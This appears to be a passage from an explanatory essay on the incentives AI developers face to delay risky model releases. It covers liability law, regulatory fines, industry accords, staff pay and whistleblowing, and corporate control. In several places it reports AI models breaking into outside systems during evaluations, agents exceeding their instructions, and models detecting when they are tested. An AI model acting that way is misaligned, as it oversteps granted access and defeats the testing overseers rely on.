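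Lawsuits have also preceded changes to products. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. That autumn Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after it was sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Both families had records of their child's conversations with one company's product. Regulators and legislators were pressing the companies at the same time, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. Both companies made these changes after releasing their products and after the alleged harm had happened.

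European law is about to make such claims easier. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims do not have to prove negligence. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if the claim is plausible and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The revised directive also no longer lets countries cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect.

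However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data, so a company bankrupted by an AI-assisted attack would need another legal route. In most cases a developer can also defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at release. That defence could matter for models whose dangerous capabilities become known only after deployment.

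In the United States, victims rely mainly on general state law on negligence and product liability. Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. That year Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would shield developers from many lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical information. This shield would lower *q* to nearly zero for the cases it covers. California's and New York's laws on the most capable models let the state seek fines but give victims of a catastrophe no new right to sue.

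### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights makes a successful claim against the developer less likely. A company that sells access usually has records of what its customers asked the model to do, and a court can order it to produce them. A criminal who runs a downloaded copy doesn't have to keep such records, so investigators may never learn which model was involved. Even if they do, the criminal may have altered the model, and the developer can argue that someone else's changes caused the harm. The EU directive gives this argument some support by making anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control liable as a manufacturer. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers might not qualify.

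Victims could reply that everybody knows who published the weights, and that the developer could foresee people training away the model's refusals. But if publication reduces the chance of liability from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10, the developer's threshold rises from 1.5% to 7.7%. The probability of catastrophe may rise as well, because the developer cannot withdraw the copies when harm begins. Lawsuits therefore tend to deter developers least from publishing weights, the one kind of release they cannot undo.

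### A model of testing, approval and liability

Even a developer that could pay for all the harm it caused might release a dangerous system because it underestimates the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines this problem with an economic model that has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its system to everyone or test it on a limited group of users. In the second, it can use what it has learned to decide whether to release the system widely or withdraw it.

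Each additional user gains something from the system but exposes every household to some expected harm. The developer charges users what the system is worth to them, so it captures the whole benefit. If no law makes it pay for the harm, it bears at most the harm that falls on one household. In a country with 100 million households, it will release systems whose expected harm is up to about 100 million times what a social planner would accept. It skips testing in many cases where the planner would require it, and when it does test, it generally exposes more people than the planner would.

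Guerreiro and colleagues then consider a rule that makes the developer pay for all the harm after it happens. If the developer and society agree about the risks, the developer makes the best possible decisions. If the developer is more optimistic, it still releases too much, because it expects to pay less than society expects it to. A developer that puts a 1% risk at 0.1% acts as if it would owe only a tenth of the damages, and one that sees no risk ignores the damages.

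A tax on expected harm, charged before release, could correct this only if the regulator knew what the developer actually believed. The tax would have to be higher for optimists, so developers would pretend to be pessimists. Required testing followed by regulatory approval avoids this problem, because the regulator sets the size of the test and decides on the wider release regardless of what the developer believes. In the model, this policy achieves the best possible outcome, even when the developer cannot pay more than its sales revenue in each period. Under that limit, liability after the harm fails even if everyone agrees about the risks.

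The 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* favoured a different combination, of required testing and liability. In that version, developers also chose how novel their systems would be, and approval alone still left them an incentive to create systems that were too risky. Testing and liability together came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap, even when developers could not pay all the damages. The running example suggests why. A 0.5% chance of losing $1.3 trillion is an expected loss of $6.5 billion, which is less than the developer gains from early release. If a test showed that the catastrophe was certain, the expected loss would rise to the full $1.3 trillion, and the developer would have a strong reason to stop. But the 2023 version assumes that testing reveals the harm perfectly. The 2026 version allows for some remaining uncertainty, which is closer to the position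 of companies whose models can detect when they are being tested.

Both versions support some control before release, but the 2026 result depends on judging outcomes by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right and the regulator is too fearful, requiring approval will keep useful models off the market. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two largely agree, and courts can enforce damages. They also note that harm may be hard to measure or to trace to one developer, which favours rules that apply before release.

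They say that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a company would deliberately limit a release to learn about risks to society. They regard the restricted release of Claude Mythos as the kind of testing their model predicts. In the model, an unregulated developer tests only if its own share of the expected harm exceeds its revenue. The Mythos release fits that prediction if Anthropic expected wide access to cause it large losses, through lawsuits or otherwise, but a company that cares about the public or its reputation might have done the same. We also can't tell from the release whether the restriction was as strict as a planner would have wanted.

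If release is irreversible, a trial release has no value in the model, and the regulator either permits or forbids release. In practice, a developer considering open weights could first test its AI system as a service that it can switch off. Such a trial would reveal less than an open release would about what people could do with the system after altering it.

### Proposals to strengthen liability

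Governments could require developers to buy insurance before releasing a model. If a model had a 0.5% chance of causing at least $100 billion of harm, $100 billion of cover would have to cost about $500 million just to meet the expected claims. The developer would pay that in advance, and the insurer could refuse cover if the tests looked inadequate. This could greatly improve a small company's incentives, because a company worth $2 billion can lose only $2 billion in court, but its premium would reflect $100 billion of harm.

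Required insurance would help less with the largest companies and the largest disasters. A company worth $1.3 trillion could already pay a $100 billion claim without insurance, and no insurer will sell it $16 trillion of cover. America's Price-Anderson Act makes nuclear operators carry private insurance and share the cost of any accident that exceeds it, but the two together provide only about $16 billion, and the Act limits the operators' liability to that amount. Insurers would also have to estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened, with less access to the models than the developers have.

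Friedman proposes shared residual liability, which would make the other leading developers pay whatever the responsible company could not. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, estimated from figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. The scheme resembles the American funds through which insurance companies cover the obligations of a failed insurer. Sharing liability would give developers a reason to watch one another, agree on safety practices and share tools that make models safer. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so that they could cooperate in this way without legal risk.

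If the other developers could pay $5 trillion between them, and one company's release carried a 1% risk of the $16 trillion catastrophe, its rivals would expect to lose $50 billion. That is five times what the company would gain by releasing early, so they could afford to pay it to wait. But the scheme does not increase what the responsible company can lose, so its threshold stays at 0.77%. Rivals would have to provide the restraint, so they must learn of the danger in time and have some means of stopping the release. They would also profit from exaggerating the danger of a competitor's model.

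Friedman recognises that companies might take more risks if others helped pay their damages. The cleanest safeguard is to make the responsible company exhaust its own money first. He also considers having the others contribute earlier, to save a company whose safety work everyone needs, and treating their contributions as loans. He concedes that any version of the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely hold the responsible company liable. Shared liability also doesn't guarantee full compensation, since a catastrophe large enough to trigger it could depress the value of every AI company at once.

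In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts act before a catastrophe by awarding punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) for smaller incidents that reveal a risk of harm too large to compensate. Suppose that a release carries a 0.2% risk of the $16 trillion catastrophe and a 10% risk of a $1 billion incident caused by the same weakness. Under ordinary liability, the developer expects to pay $2.7 billion, so it releases the model. It could not pay $14.7 trillion of the damages from the catastrophe, and 0.2% of that is $29.4 billion. If a court would add $294 billion to the damages for the smaller incident, the 10% chance of paying that sum adds the missing $29.4 billion to the developer's expected liability. The total rises to about $32 billion, so the developer delays the release.

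The method works only if warning incidents are much more common than catastrophes. If the risk of catastrophe in this example were 1%, the extra damages would have to be $1.47 trillion, more than the company is worth. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not occur, and developers would have a strong reason to conceal small incidents. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil wants to relax. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 294 times the ordinary damages.

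## Fear of regulation

A government can punish a developer without waiting for a victim to sue, and it can act before anyone is hurt. A careless release may break existing rules and earn the developer a fine. It may also cause an accident that leads legislators to write harsher rules for both the developer and its rivals.

### Fines under existing laws

The European Union threatens the largest fines. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks. If a provider intentionally or negligently breaks these rules, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The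 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

In the running example, releasing early earns the developer an extra $10 billion. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.6 billion, so the largest fine it could receive in 2026, at 3% of turnover, is about $138 million, or 1.4% of that gain. Fast-growing companies benefit because the fine is based on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and if its fourth quarter only matches its third, its maximum fine will rise to about $1.5 billion in 2027. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which is roughly the whole gain from the early release. The maximum fine therefore depends on a company's revenue, and hardly at all on how dangerous its model is.

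Developers have much less to fear from American states. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety plan, publish a report on each new model at release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties.

| Law | Largest fine | Share of the $10 billion gain | In force | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
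| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million (for Anthropic, about $138 million in 2026) | 1.4% | Fines since 2 August 2026 | Yes, mainly after the model reaches the market |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.01% | Since 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.01% to 0.03% | From 1 January 2027 | No |

A developer would have to break California's law 10,000 times before the fines equalled the gain. The Illinois legislature passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes all three state laws as transparency legislation. Anthropic supported them, but he now considers them insufficient.

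These laws still let outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety plan. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's plan required. OpenAI said the plan did not require them for this model. The embarrassment may have mattered more to the company than a possible $1 million fine.

If the EU were certain to impose the full $1.5 billion fine for the early release, the developer's gain would fall to $8.5 billion. For a developer also certain to lose any lawsuit over a catastrophe, the fine would lower the threshold from 0.77% to 0.65%, still about five times society's 0.125%. A fine imposed only after the catastrophe may add nothing to the losses of a company that is already bankrupt. Fines work best when regulators impose them for skipping a test or hiding its result, while the company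 can still pay and nobody has been harmed.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Besides fining a provider, the Commission can ask it to restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it, under the European Commission's *Article 93*. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine under the same 3% ceiling.

Withdrawing a model from the European market could cost a developer more than the fine. If a fifth of the $10 billion in revenue came from European customers, losing them would cost $2 billion. But the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere, and if it helped someone in another country build a biological weapon, Europeans would be in danger too. The power to order a withdrawal is weakest for models with open weights, because no provider can recall them.

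The Act also doesn't require developers to get approval before each release, which Guerreiro and colleagues recommend based on their model. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act does not cover models in testing even then.

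The Commission may first test these powers on OpenAI and Anthropic, because models from both companies broke into outside organisations' systems during evaluations. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission asked both companies for information in October. By December it was planning formal proceedings, which might be delayed until January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it had only sent questions and was still assessing the replies.

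Cases under the EU's AI Act take time. A provider can answer the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Christoph compares the Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened cases against several platforms soon after that law began to apply to them, but none led to a fine in the first year. The Commission fined X, the first platform to face formal proceedings, in December 2025, two years after those proceedings began. The team that oversees the most capable AI models is small, and Christoph cites a report recommending that the EU have at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. A developer deciding whether to release a model this month can reasonably expect to have replaced it before the Commission reaches a decision.

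### When one company's accident brings rules for all

Developers may worry more about the laws that would follow a disaster. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic's business, even if its own models were not to blame. Legislators could require licences, ban some kinds of model or limit how much computing power a company may use.

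This threat is large for the industry but much smaller for the company deciding on a release. Suppose that an accident would bring rules costing the industry *R*, spread evenly over *n* similar developers. The developer that caused the accident would lose only *R*/*n*. If it gains *G* by releasing early, fear of new rules alone will make it wait if

*p* × *R*/*n* > *G*, that is, if *p* > *nG*/*R*.

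With ten developers, a total cost of $1 trillion and the usual gain of $10 billion, the developer waits only if the chance of an accident is above 10%. A single company that owned the whole industry would wait if the chance were above 1%. Neither threshold accounts for harm to the public.

A developer's own caution also does little to protect it from harsh rules. If each of the ten developers has a 1% chance of causing such an accident in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.6%. A developer that eliminates its own risk bears the full burden of doing so, but lowers this chance only to 8.6%.

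The costs may not fall evenly across companies. Customers may abandon the company responsible, and regulators may treat it more severely than its rivals. If that company bore three-tenths of the industry's loss instead of one-tenth, its threshold would fall from 10% to 3.3%. But strict rules often hurt small companies most, since a large one can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. A market leader might even welcome rules that kept new competitors out.

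Fear of new rules also overlaps with fear of lawsuits. A developer with an even chance of losing $1.3 trillion in court delays release if the risk exceeds 1.54%. If it would also lose $100 billion to new rules whenever it escaped liability, that threshold would fall only to 1.43%. Fear of regulation adds more caution in cases that rarely reach court, such as an alarming incident with few identifiable victims.

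### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

Companies that suffer from one another's accidents have a reason to watch one another. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Another serious accident at any plant could have closed plants everywhere, so before the end of the year American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) tells INPO's history.

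INPO sent teams of engineers, many of them borrowed from other utilities, to examine and grade each plant. It then presented the grades at meetings of the utilities' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the others. The industry's own insurer also took the grades into account. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the following decade, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also tightening its rules, so the improvement cannot all be credited to INPO.

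Several conditions made this possible. Most utilities had local monopolies, so one could teach another how to run a reactor without losing customers to it. State regulators generally let utilities recover the cost of improvements through electricity prices. The utilities ran similar reactors, so inspectors could compare one plant with another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also shut down a plant.

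That last condition mattered at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where peer pressure failed until a regulator stopped the plant from earning money. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then pressed the owner's board to replace the people in charge, and the company's top executives left.

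Like the utilities, AI developers are exposed to a backlash against their whole industry, but few of these conditions apply to them. They compete for the same customers, and much of what an inspector would need to see is commercially valuable. A developer that delays a release cannot pass the cost on to captive customers. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety practices, but it does not grade its members' models or decide whether members may release them. The United States does not require developers to have a licence that an agency could revoke.

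### Lobbying, and requests for binding rules

A developer that fears new rules can also spend money to prevent them, which may be far cheaper than caution. Suppose that an early release has a 1% chance of causing an accident, after which new rules would cost the developer $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion. Waiting six months would avoid that loss but cost $10 billion. A $100 million political campaign that halved the chance of legislators acting after an accident would cut the expected loss by $500 million. The developer would therefore pay for the campaign and release the model. Its rivals would benefit from the campaign too, which weakens each company's reason to pay, but companies can easily pool their money. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm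 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

State governments have repeatedly weakened or rejected provisions that would restrain releases. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains no such ban. In 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar ban and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version dropped the ban and cut the fines by 90%. Lobbying was probably not the only cause, since both governors also worried about driving a valuable industry away. Still, developers have good reason to think they can influence regulation.

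Not every developer has used that influence to keep rules weak. Amodei wants the law to require independent testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release if the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He promises substantial financial backing for it, and Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

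Sacks has accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to capture regulators. The company could gain from rules that rivals found harder to meet. But a government power to block releases would also threaten Anthropic's own revenue, so asking for one is better evidence of concern than promising to be careful. A developer can sincerely want a rule that binds everybody while being unwilling to follow it alone, because it would lose less ground if its competitors had to follow the rule too. Amodei's proposal thus counts against relying on self-interest, because the head of a leading developer thinks the government needs the power to overrule companies like his.

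### The White House accord

The incidents of summer 2026 were an early test of whether alarming AI behaviour would bring harsh rules in the United States. The Trump administration responded with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

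Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, particularly for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and tries to prevent them from entering other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and then an outside auditor or evaluator does the same. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

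In December the companies agreed with the administration to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would only "aim to" have the board committee meet by the January date.

The accord creates no fines and gives neither the auditor nor the government power to stop a release. It does not appoint a common auditor or set one testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Its text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later.

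The audits could still make some releases riskier for the company. If an auditor warned the board about a weakness and the company released the model anyway, victims who obtained the warning in court could prove negligence much more easily. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might also act against a company that misled customers about keeping its commitments. Both risks depend on the auditor finding the danger and putting it in writing, and a company that picks and pays its own auditor has some influence over whether that happens.

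## Safety-minded staff and company structure

A developer's employees usually learn about a model's dangers before any auditor. If enough of them care about harm to outsiders, they could make the company more cautious than its shareholders would want. Whether they can hold back a particular release depends on what they know, who makes the decision, and what they would risk by objecting.

### How employees can hold back a release

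Employees who test models have the most direct influence, because managers rely on them to find out what a model can do. They need enough time to test properly. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week, and had invited staff to the launch party before testing began.

Testers also need someone with authority to act on what they find. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety plan, an internal group makes a recommendation, executives decide, and the board can reverse their decision. Anthropic's 2024 plan left the decision to the chief executive and one other officer. Companies can bypass a formal approval process. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a GPT-4 version of its Bing search engine on people in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

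Internal objections sometimes delay a release. According to Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because its researchers had raised security concerns. OpenAI had just disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, so managers may have been unusually willing to listen.

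Employees who lose an argument can threaten to leave, and skilled researchers are expensive to replace. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that Microsoft has offered top engineers shares worth nearly $2 million on joining, and that a few researchers have received offers in the hundreds of millions. If each resignation cost a developer $20 million in recruitment and delayed work, it would take 500 resignations to cancel the $10 billion gain from releasing early in the running example. That is almost a tenth of Anthropic's staff, although a few researchers may be worth far more than $20 million each. The threat must also come before the release, because people who have already left can no longer threaten to leave.

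Finally, employees can warn the public. Outsiders can rarely check such a warning, so they have to judge whether the employee knows enough and whether they have a motive to exaggerate. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at Anthropic, was unusually credible. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he resigned in September 2026, two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he published a post accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly. It had more than 115 million views within days.

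Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would cut corners later under pressure to race. His warning therefore gave nobody a reason to stop a particular release. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) presents the essay as a response to Coxon. But the essay also followed a summer of security incidents, and Amodei might have written it anyway.

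### Pay in shares

AI companies pay much of their employees' income in shares. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That is an average of $44 million each, or about $17 million if the estimate includes the seven founders. Early employees own far more than recent ones. An employee who received $100,000 in shares in 2023 held shares worth about $23 million on paper by August 2026, according to Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026). On the first day of trading, employees other than the founders could sell at most 10% of their holdings, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price.

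Suppose a tester owns $17 million of shares in a developer worth $1.3 trillion. If releasing early adds $10 billion to the company's value, the tester gains about $131,000. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the company, the tester would lose all $17 million. The tester's shares give them a reason to object only if the risk is above 0.77% (131,000/17,000,000), the same threshold that fear of lawsuits gives the company. At a risk of 0.5%, society should wait, but the tester makes money on average by approving the release. Owning more shares raises the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so the threshold stays the same.

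*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the people who judge whether a model is safe to build and release should receive no shares, so that they would not lose a large sum by raising concerns. A commenter estimated that mid-level engineers at large AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. Replacing the shares with cash would cost about $600 million a year for 1,000 people, but about $60 million for 100 evaluators. The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator, which is difficult if executives make the final judgement.

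The strongest objection the post reports is that a warning is more credible from an evaluator who owns shares, because managers can see that the evaluator stands to lose money. They might dismiss the same warning from someone with nothing to lose. The post answers that a company should act on the estimated risk, preferably under rules it set beforehand, and that evaluators should not have to make a personal sacrifice to be heard. The person who raised the objection agreed but did not expect AI companies to have such a system. Even so, that person favoured paying evaluators in cash.

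An objection that would cost an evaluator money helps only if the evaluator makes it. If owning shares deters half of the evaluators who would otherwise object, each remaining objection has to be twice as likely to succeed to make up for the objections lost. Paying evaluators in cash instead removes a reason to approve a dangerous release but doesn't give them a reason to oppose it, so it works best for evaluators who already care about the public. Even those evaluators would still depend on the company for their jobs.

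Delay does not always hurt the share price. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when it announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). An employee with $17 million in shares would have gained about $1.2 million. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have welcomed other parts of the announcement. But if investors come to fear an accident more than a delay, owning shares will give employees a reason to be careful.

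### Who leaves and who stays

When worried employees resign, those who remain are on average less worried. Suppose three members of a ten-person team put the risk of a release at 2% and the other seven put it at 0.05%. Their average estimate is 0.64%, well above society's threshold of 0.125%. If the three leave, the average falls to 0.05%, and the team will recommend release even though the model is no safer.

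Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Their departure removed cautious people from one leading developer and created another. In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, TechRepublic reports. If safety was part of the attraction, these moves made Anthropic more cautious and OpenAI less so.

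OpenAI lost more of its safety researchers in 2024. A year earlier, it had set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic. The resignations did not delay GPT-4o, which OpenAI had announced the day before Sutskever left.

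Anthropic has since had prominent departures too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, left in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to "truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. Such cases don't show that concerned employees leave more often than others. In SignalFire's figures, 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, the highest share among the large developers. Rapid growth may have changed the company more than resignations have. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. According to Exame, Amodei has worried about recruits who come for the pay instead of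 the mission.

Some concerned employees stay because they hope to influence later decisions. They may keep quiet about a moderate risk so that colleagues will listen to them about a severe one. That can be sensible, since people stop listening to someone who objects to everything. But an employee who saves their objection for a release with a 5% risk may let through ten releases with a 0.5% risk each, which together carry about the same risk. It is hard to know how common this is, because people who keep quiet leave little evidence.

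Employees who stay can still speak publicly about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His frankness suggests that Anthropic tolerates open disagreement.

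### Exit agreements and whistleblower protection

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance there, refused to sign, although he believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, though the threat alone could have silenced people. The company dropped the clause and released former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

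The following month, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

California partly closed this gap with SB 53. Since January 2026, developers of the most capable models may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These employees can report the danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate. The largest developers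 must also provide an anonymous reporting channel.

However, this protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might not qualify, and the Act does not protect anyone for going to the press. Even a protected report may not prevent a release, because SB 53 gives California's officials no power to stop one.

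Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former employees. They also protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But most researchers at the leading developers work in the United States, where these rules may give them little help.

When Anthropic listed its shares, its staff came under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The law could protect staff who reported that Anthropic had lied to investors about a model's safety, but not those who only thought a lawful release was too dangerous. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect AI workers nationwide who report serious dangers to public safety.

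### OpenAI's board and foundation

Directors, unlike employees, can order executives not to release a model and dismiss those who disobey. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors brought him back and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

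The dispute was not about a release, and WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated it for OpenAI, concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety. But the employees showed that they could defeat a board acting within its legal authority. Many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt, though loyalty to Altman and the board's failure to explain itself probably mattered too. The directors had also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said they had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 release from Twitter.

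OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Before agreeing not to oppose the change, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a safeguard that lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if OpenAI's own safety plan would permit it. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

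The foundation can therefore block a release, but it is less certain that it would. When the new structure took effect, everyone on the foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. The foundation held about 26% of the company, so it would receive about $2.6 billion of a $10 billion gain from an early release. It plans to spend its wealth on good causes, so the money is less tempting to its directors personally, but they still have a reason to want it. In November 2025, the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release, and he declined to say, citing confidentiality. OpenAI attributed the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra to its researchers' concerns and did not publicly credit the committee.

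### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders kept control of most shareholder votes when the company went public. They jointly own Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The founders decide by majority how to vote that share, so any four of them can outvote all other shareholders, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees gain nothing from a rise in the share price, is supposed to balance the founders' power. It elects three of the company's seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, which in practice lets the founders choose them. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must approve that director's appointment or removal, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.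 The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee.

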